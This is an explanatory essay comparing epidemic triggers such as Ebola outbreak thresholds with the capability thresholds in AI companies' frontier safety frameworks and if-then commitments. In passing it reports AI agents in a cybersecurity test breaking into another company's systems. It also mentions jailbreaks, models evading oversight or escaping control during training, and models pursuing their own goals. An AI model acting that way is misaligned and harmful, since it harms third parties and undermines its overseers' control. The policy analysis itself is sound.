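# Choosing Triggers for Action Before Danger Is Visible: AI Thresholds and the Record of Epidemic Triggers

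## What a trigger is, and the two ways it can go wrong

A trigger is a condition, agreed on in advance, that sets off a planned response. Health ministries use triggers against epidemics. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have also been writing triggers since September 2023, when one of them, Anthropic (2023), released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Their triggers are for dangers that have not yet appeared.

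The trigger for Ebola is simple. According to *A Call to Action to Enhance Filovirus Disease Outbreak Preparedness and Response* (Roddy, 2014), a single laboratory-confirmed case makes an outbreak, and without one the World Health Organization (WHO) does not recognise an outbreak, however strong the suspicion. On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in eight samples. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its 17th Ebola outbreak the same day, according to the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2026).

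Anthropic has a comparable rule for its own models. Its 2024 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards, called ASL-3, protect against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits to at least those protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. A published policy that links levels of ability to safeguards is called a frontier safety framework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

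### The parts of a trigger

Both rules have the same parts: a measurement, a threshold, a response, and a person or body responsible for deciding when the measurement has reached the threshold. They also have, or should have, a way to end the response.

For Ebola, the measurement is a blood test for the virus's genetic material or for antibodies against it, and the level is one positive result. The level is that low because early in an outbreak there is too little data to estimate a growth rate or a death rate. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) argues that yes-or-no and qualitative triggers may matter more at that stage than later.

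*Technical Guidelines for Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response in Sierra Leone* (2020), from the country's Ministry of Health and Sanitation, sets out a response in two steps. The alert threshold is one suspected case, which in ordinary times means a fever that resists the usual treatments plus a sign such as bleeding gums. Staff then isolate the patient, take a specimen, phone the authorities and start tracing contacts. The action threshold is one confirmed case, after which the response also includes an isolation ward, quarantine for high-risk contacts, fever screening at the entrances of health facilities and a notice to the WHO.

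Several parties share the decision. A laboratory reports the result and the health ministry declares the outbreak, but only the WHO's Director-General can declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alert. WHO's *Temporary recommendations* (2026) date the PHEIC declaration for the Bundibugyo epidemic to 17 May.

The trigger for declaring an Ebola outbreak over is also numerical. It is 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. In Nigeria, an infected traveller landed on 20 July 2014 and set off a chain of 19 infections and seven deaths, and the country reached day 42 on 20 October (Infection Control Today, 2014). Applying the rule also requires choosing when to start counting. Nigeria counted from the last day that anyone in the country had contact with a confirmed or probable case, whereas the count reported in UN News'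 *UN health agency declares end to latest Ebola outbreak in DR Congo* (2017) started from the last patient's second negative test.

The AI trigger has the same parts in vaguer form. The company measures a model's abilities with tests called evaluations. The level is a phrase, "significantly help", whereas the Ebola rule uses a number. The company itself decides whether a model has reached that level. The least clear part is how the trigger stands down. Unlike a patient, who recovers, a model keeps its abilities, so the grounds for relaxing would have to be something else, such as better tests or better defences in the wider world. The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4.

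A trigger that requires several conditions at once seldom fires by mistake but often fails to fire when it should, and a trigger that requires only one of several has the opposite problem. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which offered money for epidemics that cross borders, combined conditions on case counts, deaths, geographic spread, growth rate and other measures, all of which had to be met. *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response* (Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues, 2025) describes a cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which any one of three events can release the money: an unusual run of cases over three weeks in a province where cholera is endemic, a similar run where it is not, or a shock such as a flood that raises the risk.

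### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires and the danger does not follow. A miss occurs when the danger arrives and the trigger has not fired, or fired too late to help. Late firing counts as a miss because a trigger can work exactly as designed and still fail. For example, the Congolese ministry declared its outbreak on the day of the laboratory result, but three days later there were already 516 suspected cases and 131 suspected deaths, by PAHO's count.

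Lead time is the time between a trigger firing and the harm it should prevent. When a 72-hour forecast shows a Category 3 cyclone making landfall with winds of 120 km/h or more, Mozambican Red Cross volunteers have three days to hand out buckets, soap and water-purification tablets before damaged pipes and latrines can spread cholera. Most triggers are less favorable, because signs that appear earlier tend to be less certain. Alcayna and colleagues treat each kind of outbreak trigger as a trade-off between lead time and certainty.

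Whether an alarm was false also depends on what counts as the danger. Roddy's table of Ebola and Marburg outbreaks from 1967 to September 2014 includes ten with exactly one patient, four of them laboratory accidents. It also includes the West African epidemic, which had reached 5,864 cases by then and was still growing. The one-case rule treats all of these outbreaks alike. None of the ten was a false alarm if the danger is infection with the virus, but all ten were if the danger is an epidemic, unless the response prevented one. A single outbreak can't show whether it did.

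A trigger's sensitivity is the share of real dangers for which it fires. Its specificity is the share of harmless situations in which it does not fire, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Liberia's surveillance guidelines (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2021) use two channels with opposite faults. One collects reports of unusual events from villagers, health workers and the media. It is very sensitive, so staff must sort and verify the reports before anyone responds. The other collects routine counts from clinics and is good for tracking trends, but a small outbreak can disappear in the averages.

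A trigger can also lose its sensitivity even if its rule stays the same. The guidelines of Sierra Leone's Ministry of Health and Sanitation give GeneXpert, an automated genetic test, as an example of how to confirm Ebola or Marburg after a rapid test. In May 2026 the WHO warned that GeneXpert cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. A clinic that relied on GeneXpert would have had an Ebola trigger that could not fire in this epidemic.

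Most measurements come in degrees, so somebody must choose a cut-off. Suppose border staff screen travellers for Ebola with only a thermometer. If the cut-off is 37.5 °C, they will stop nearly everyone who is ill with the virus, but also many people who have malaria or a cold. If it is 39.5 °C, they will stop fewer people who don't have Ebola, but they will miss some who do. Plotting the sensitivity of every possible cut-off against its false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the trigger never fires, to the top right, where it always fires. A worthless measurement gives a straight diagonal, because every gain in sensitivity brings an equal rise in the false-positive rate. A good measurement gives a curve that bows towards the top left.

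Changing the cut-off only moves the trigger along its curve, trading misses for false alarms. To have fewer of both, the staff need a better measurement, which would give the trigger a different curve. People who argue over whether an AI threshold is too strict may be disagreeing about where to set the cut-off or, separately, about whether the tests measure anything useful.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

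Weather forecasters have a simple way to choose the cut-off, the cost-loss rule. Suppose that acting costs C, and that if the danger is real, acting averts a loss of L. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting costs C whatever happens. So acting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L.

With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%. If one alarm in a hundred is true, responding to a hundred alarms costs 100 and averts one loss of 100, which breaks even. Up to 99 false alarms for each true one are therefore acceptable, and responding may have been the right decision each time even if fifty alarms in a row were false.

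The rule makes sense of the two steps in the Ebola guidelines. Isolating one feverish patient is a small burden, so staff can do it on suspicion alone. An isolation ward and a round of quarantines are a much larger burden, so staff wait for laboratory results. How much evidence is enough depends on the action it is supposed to justify.

As it stands the rule leaves out time. A response seldom averts the whole loss, and the later it starts the less it averts. If it averts only a fraction e, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). This is where lead time comes in, and it can overturn the natural preference for signs one can trust. Keep C = 1 and L = 100, and compare two signs that both precede every real danger. The early sign is right one time in twenty, and acting on it averts 80% of the loss. The late sign is right every other time, but by then only 5% of the loss is avoidable. For each real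 danger, the early sign brings twenty responses, which cost 20 and save 80. The late sign brings two, which cost 2 and save 5. The unreliable sign is better by a wide margin. (The numbers are invented, and others would favour the late sign. With C = 5 the early one costs 100 to save 80.)

The rule also doesn't account for who bears C and who bears L. A company that holds back a model bears nearly all of C, while most of L would fall on strangers. If the company expects to bear a tenth of the harm, its own break-even probability is 10% when the public's is 1%. The company and the public can then apply the rule correctly to the same evidence and disagree about whether to act, so it matters who decides. The rule also assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first, which would not hold if false alarms reduced their trust.

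### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

When a danger is rare, even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of situations are dangerous, that the trigger has a sensitivity of 90%, and that its false-positive rate is 5%. Over 10,000 situations the counts come out like this:

| | Danger is real | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 90 | 495 | 585 |
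| Trigger stays silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%, because harmless situations are so common that the 5% that set off false alarms far outnumber the real dangers. Catching all 100 dangers would raise the share of true alarms to only 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

By the cost-loss rule, a trigger whose alarms are right only 15% of the time is still a very good one if responses are cheap. With C = 1 and L = 100, the 585 responses cost 585 and avert losses of 9,000. If each response costs 20, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and the same responses cost 11,700 to avert the same 9,000. Whether a high share of false alarms counts against a trigger therefore depends on what each response costs.

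The same reasoning finds the best cut-off on the ROC curve. Lowering the cut-off a little catches a few more real dangers, each worth L − C, and adds some false alarms, each costing C. If b is the base rate, the share of situations that are dangerous, the two effects balance where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − b) / b) × (C / (L − C)).

With b = 1%, C = 1 and L = 100, the slope is 99 × 1/99 = 1, so loosening the trigger is worthwhile as long as sensitivity rises faster than the false-positive rate. A rarer danger makes the required slope steeper, which favors a stricter cut-off, while a larger loss makes it shallower, which favors a looser one. Some people think an AI catastrophe may be both very unlikely and very large. In that case the two effects oppose each other, and the best cut-off depends on numbers that are hard to estimate.

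Base rates also change, and triggers should change with them. On 22 May 2026 the WHO advised countries bordering the affected states to treat a single suspected Ebola case, a contact of one, or even a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency, and to investigate within 24 hours. A cluster of unexplained deaths is weak evidence of Ebola in an ordinary year, but much stronger evidence in a country bordering an epidemic. If the base rate in the table were 10% instead of 1%, two alarms in three would be true without any improvement in the trigger.

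### When nobody has seen the danger yet

Rough inputs for these calculations exist for Ebola and Marburg, because Roddy could list 41 declared outbreaks since 1967. Nobody can draw up such a list for catastrophes caused by AI. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that a trigger catches, so it can't be calculated when there are no real dangers to count. The base rate is unknown for the same reason. The false-positive rate looks easier to estimate, since plenty of models have done no great harm. But when a trigger fires and nothing bad follows, the alarm may have been false, the safeguards may have worked, or the harm may not have happened yet.

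A clean record is only limited evidence of safety here. If a hundred models have come out and none has caused a catastrophe, the risk per model could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), three times the break-even probability in the example above. That estimate also assumes that the next model is much like the last hundred, and a central worry about AI is that new models may differ from earlier ones.

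Companies have had to act without knowing even the probability of harm. Several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The absence of an attack since then does not settle whether those were false alarms, for the reasons just given.

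Bengio and colleagues call the general predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is close to the choice between false alarms and misses, but the cost-loss rule counts the cost of a wasted response, C, only once, and an entrenched regulation can keep imposing costs. The rule can therefore understate the cost of a false alarm when a trigger has no way to stand down.

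People who accept the dilemma disagree about what to do. Some favour if-then commitments, which require safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X, with delay if they are not. Others want early-warning indicators, signs that are easier to observe than the danger and should appear before it. A third group would instead rely on judgement at the time, and a fourth would restrict AI development now, without waiting for any trigger. They disagree on five questions: whether anyone can tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold, whether pre-set triggers fire in time, whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, how far the harm from a false alarm can be reduced, and whether commitments hold once the trigger fires.

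## The case for tying safeguards to a capability fixed in advance

The cost-loss rule needs the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows for AI. Supporters of if-then commitments instead ask what a model can do, which is easier to answer because a company can test it in a laboratory before anyone is harmed. People who will never agree on the odds of disaster may still agree that a model able to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon should not be sold openly. The commitment costs little beyond the tests until such a model exists, and the expensive safeguards then apply to that model but not to harmless ones.

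Holden Karnofsky set out this case in 2024 in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic and, as he discloses in both papers, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

### Karnofsky's example

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) develops a single commitment from a hypothesis about who can make weapons. Some chemical and biological weapons require only a modest budget and no especially scarce materials, so a lack of expertise is what stops most people from making them. Few people have the expertise, and very few of those want to kill at random. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video. If an AI model could provide the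 same coaching, anyone with access to the model would have an adviser.

The "if" is therefore a model whose advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky roughly describes this person as having a college education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He gives more than 10% as an example of a "substantial chance".

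The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model to users only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

Neither safeguard is much use alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Even if jailbreaks were solved, someone who stole the weights could undo the refusal training, and so could anyone who downloaded an open model, one whose weights the developer has published. Karnofsky sees a case for barring the open release of any model with this capability, but he doesn't settle the question because open models also bring large benefits.

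If a developer can't provide both safeguards, it must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The ban on storage gives the commitment much of its force, because a company that finishes training such a model without adequate security has already broken it. To avoid that, the company has to slow down before reaching the threshold, which Karnofsky expects to mean pausing development once warning signs appear. Some companies build in a buffer for the same reason, setting the trigger to fire when a model is close to the capability.

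### Four kinds of test, from slow to quick

The most direct way to test whether a model has the capability would be an experiment on people. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented novices, give them basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, and tell them to make and release a particular weapon. A control group would get the same task and everything except the model. If the novices with the model succeeded fairly often, and more often than the control group, the model would be over the threshold. Nobody can run this experiment, because any participant who succeeded would have released a weapon.

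A laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in comes closest. The novices might work with a pathogen that does not spread among humans and attempt only the steps that are hardest for the weapon in question. This makes the trial safe and somewhat quicker, but the result depends on judging that the stand-in is as difficult to handle as the real thing and that someone who can manage each hard step separately could also combine them. The trial is still expensive and slow, and it was not the main method in use in 2024.

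Researchers can also replace the model with a human expert, whom some novices can message on Slack while others work alone. This experiment is much less relevant because it doesn't test an AI model, but it shows which steps people fail at and when advice helps. Researchers can then use the transcripts to build fast automated tests. For example, a model could diagnose a problem from a participant's photograph of work in progress, and researchers could compare its diagnosis with the expert's. The experiment also tests whether expert coaching helps novices much. If it doesn't, there is less reason to fear a model that coaches as well as an expert.

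The quickest tests are sets of questions about biology or chemistry, which a model answers itself or helps a person answer. Most evaluations in 2024 were of this sort. Their designers deliberately make them easier than the real task. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the laboratory work, so a bad score is good evidence of safety. A good score is much weaker evidence of danger, just as passing a written virology exam doesn't show that a student can grow a virus.

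Question sets can therefore show that a model is below the threshold, but not that it has reached it. That was enough in 2024, when Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close to the threshold. By 2025, such tests could no longer rule out that several companies' newest models had reached it.

Karnofsky (2024) anticipates this problem in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* and proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success in the world. But the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so it should assume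 a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption. In terms of the cost-loss rule, Karnofsky accepts some false alarms about models that pass the limit eval because further testing can't reduce the remaining uncertainty.

### Choosing the thresholds

Until then, AI companies had proposed most of the thresholds, with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky offers five criteria.

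- An AI model with the capability would plausibly add to the risks that society already faces.
- Keeping the risk low could take difficult safeguards. Where a cheap measure would do, developers can simply adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, with no need for a trigger.
- Without those safeguards the damage could be very high. He looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion, or both.
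- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The requirement of high damage rules out more capabilities than it seems to, because the damage estimate has to include how people would respond. If a model turned out to be very good at fraud, early losses would push banks to spend more on detecting it, perhaps with the same kind of AI, and the worst might never happen. People would have much less opportunity to learn from early losses in a pandemic.

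Six candidates survive, and Karnofsky presents them as starting points for argument.

| Capability | Main worry | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Far more people could attempt an attack | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More states with secret programmes, and weapons worse than natural pandemics | People with some expertise attempt tasks that normally need the best |
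| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Attacks on power and water; theft of secrets and of AI models | Cyber specialists attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | More attacks than defenders can patch against | Researchers who hunt for flaws work with the model, to see if they find more |
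| Greatly increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar | Elections tilted towards the rich or the unscrupulous | Persuasion experts try to beat the cost per vote of television adverts and canvassing |
| Doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress compared with 2022–2024 | Dangers of many kinds arriving faster than safeguards | Tasks from real AI research jobs; tracking the pace of progress |

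The case is stronger for some of the six thresholds than for others. For biological weapons, Karnofsky can point to COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars. For software flaws, he can point to NotPetya, a 2017 attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but he grants that the argument for either cyber threshold is probably weaker than for some of the others. For persuasion, nobody knows what companies should do once a model reaches the threshold. If they forbid political persuasion, those who break the rules gain an advantage, so in some cases the best response might be to let everyone use the model for it.

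Automated AI research is on the list mainly because it could lead to the other dangers. The top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and Karnofsky thinks a model able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at research in general, so reaching this threshold would also be an early sign of AI that can do research in fields such as robotics.

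### What supporters expect to gain

The first benefit Karnofsky claims is that people who disagree about when, or whether, the weapons capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects it next year can sign because the commitment would soon require serious safeguards, while someone who expects it never to arrive can sign because little more than testing would be required. This depends on how accurate the tests are. If false alarms are common, the sceptic will have to adopt safeguards anyway, and if misses are common, the worried party won't get the safeguards it signed up for.

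A commitment also lets evaluation designers ask whether a model is close to a specific threshold. That question can have a clear answer, unlike the question of whether the model is dangerous, and designers can check tests that use few resources against more intensive tests that address the same question.

Fixing the threshold in advance also helps companies plan. Defences against jailbreaks and theft take years to build, and a company that forecasts when its models will reach the threshold can work backwards to decide whom to hire and when. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 safeguards in time. Karnofsky hopes that companies would then compete on safeguards, since none could sell a powerful model without them. However, the schedule depends on an accurate forecast, and a commitment does not by itself improve the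 forecast.

The last benefit is that companies' frameworks could serve as a prototype for law. Companies would try out thresholds and tests, standards bodies and auditors would take over the ones that worked, and legislators could then write rules already shown to be practical. Karnofsky thought this last stage might begin about two years after he wrote, in late 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies' own frameworks have therefore become part of how they comply with the law, at roughly the time Karnofsky thought this might happen.

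### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 modeled its graded safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A model reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development where necessary to comply with the policy.

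OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. As Karnofsky describes it, the company could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing only those that scored high or below. The scale therefore had two triggers, with a high score stopping release and a critical score also stopping further development.

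Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the framework's four domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. This version defined dangerous levels of capability and a range of possible safeguards, but it did not fix in advance which safeguards each level required, leaving the company to decide case by case.

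At the AI summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies, by Karnofsky's count, jointly promised to have frameworks ready for the next summit, in France in 2025. Each company would name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were also to seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, but each still set its own thresholds.

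METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Thresholds for specific capabilities are one of the common elements it identifies.

The early texts also became more exact. Anthropic's version of May 2025, since replaced, set two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. One of the research thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. A model that reached it required ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic expected that a model able to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not yet specified them. If Anthropic could not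 show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

### The current OpenAI text

OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be listed, a danger must meet five conditions. It must have a plausible path to severe harm, tests must track it closely, and the harm must amount to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are close to Karnofsky's, but the threshold for financial damage is higher than his.

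Two levels have replaced the original four. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented route to severe harm. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, regardless of release plans.

In biology, High means giving "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat. This closely resembles Karnofsky's example, but it leaves out his amounts of money and time and his 10% chance. The self-improvement thresholds are more exact. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in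 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. For all three kinds of capability, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework no longer includes persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidates. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigns.

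A model reached the Critical level for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and was pausing all work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

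The threshold was one of several things that slowed Astra down. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early test results as reasons for the slowdown, and promises a revised framework that goes further than the present one.

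### The current Google DeepMind text

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found that it was still the newest edition in late September. The framework sets five main thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind labels exploratory. The framework therefore still has a threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped. The other two concern AI research. A model crosses one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at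 about the same cost.

Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One is for weapons. The other is for a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. Each critical level also has an alert threshold beneath it, which should fire if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

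Each critical level now has a recommended security level, which the 2024 version lacked. The scale comes from RAND, a research organisation that graded the protection model weights need against different kinds of thief. For the three misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends level 2+, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that can speed up AI research and level 4 for those that can fully automate it.

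These are recommendations, and the company may depart from them. It can accept a lower level of security if, for example, that level matches what other developers apply to similar models. When deciding whether to release a model, it can also consider that a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards, since one more such model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for each company alone, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind partly concedes this when it writes that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

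Google has since applied the new thresholds in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked levels. The report finds that some parts of AI research are being automated, but that there is no significant acceleration from end to end.

### Extending the idea to states and to demonstrated harms

A company that delays a model may fall behind one that does not. A treaty could remove that problem, at least among the countries that sign it. In late 2024 a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would have to include the United States and China. Signatories would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide what counts as too close. AI for a single purpose,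 such as climate modelling, could continue, and so could more general systems if their developers showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a limit borrowed from nuclear reactors.

No developer could show that from experience. After a hundred models without a catastrophe, the risk from each could still be as high as about 3%. By the same arithmetic, it would take 150,000 model-years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit down to 0.002%. A developer would have to argue from how the system works, and there is no agreement yet on what that argument would look like. On enforcement, the proposal says that signatories would have an interest in checking on one another, which is likely, but it does not explain how they would do it.

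Some academics and politicians want AI policy to be "evidence-based", by which they often mean that governments should not regulate catastrophic risks before there is evidence of them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that if-then commitments already meet this demand, because no restriction applies until a test shows that it should. It quotes a paper by prominent advocates of evidence-based policy that calls for a plan matching conditions to responses. The paper's conditions include both model capabilities and "specific demonstrated harms".

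A trigger based on demonstrated harm has few false alarms because the harm has already happened, but for the same reason it can't prevent the first catastrophe. It is more useful where harm happens a little at a time, as with fraud, or where a minor incident gives warning of a major one. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI such a warning, and the company stopped training runs because of both the break-in and a test finding.

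Transformer also sets out three views on enforcing the commitments: they could stay voluntary, governments could require companies to write their own and keep to them, or governments could write them. It prefers the second, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will break voluntary promises and that nobody yet knows enough to put particular thresholds into law. But if governments waited until a model crossed a threshold and legislation then took 24 months, the law might well come too late.

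### The limits Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky called the work of 2024 "experimenting and prototyping". He expected that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He warned that if-then commitments might not be mature enough to contain the risks if AI advanced quickly. He also thought voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

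He conceded that testing will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model, because a different prompt, further training or better tools might bring it out. He also accepted that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the danger is both huge and imminent. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the harms and benefits of a technology in advance, and he had no proof that any particular risk outweighs the benefits of the model that poses it.

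He also granted that the commitments are meant for sudden catastrophes that someone could prevent. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to notice and react than to commit in advance.

Enforcement troubled him more. Reckless developers may get ahead if only careful ones keep their commitments, and he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for that case. He pointed out that almost any way of reducing AI risk has this problem, but it is more serious for a policy whose central promise is to delay.

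Finally, the most important dangers may be ones nobody has written a threshold for. Karnofsky replies that the same safeguards work against many different threats. Strong security for model weights, for instance, would help protect against theft whatever the thief wanted the model for.

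## The case for acting on earlier and cruder signs

A trigger tied to the dangerous capability itself may come too late, because the company could still need months to build safeguards. Some people therefore want to tie the trigger to something that comes earlier, such as a weaker form of the same capability, the amount of computing used in training, or a minor incident. These signs are less exact than a test of the capability, but they leave more time.

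In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that AI needs testing and reporting much earlier in development than other technologies do. Harm can begin before release, for instance if a model escapes its developers' control during training. Developers are also often surprised by what a new model can do, and abilities may arrive in jumps. The proposal is for a project in which the US government builds advanced AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

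How much a late warning matters depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that if the worry is misuse, thorough tests after training can still catch a sudden new ability, and the company can decide not to release the model. But when a model pursues goals of its own, training it and using it inside the company may already be enough to cause a catastrophe.

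### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind (2024) promised in its first framework to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level. The February 2025 version added alert thresholds to these tests. An alert threshold only has to cover the time until the next test, so the right threshold depends on how soon that test is. A model that needs no alert if the next test is a week away may need one if it is a year away.

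The buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. If progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. After an alert, experts first assess the model more closely. Under the 2025 text, the company might then only add tests if the model was still quite far from the critical level, or pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards looked insufficient. The April 2026 text also allows Google DeepMind to update the alert threshold if the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. That is a reasonable response to an alert that comes too early, but it also lets the company change the threshold for its own alerts.

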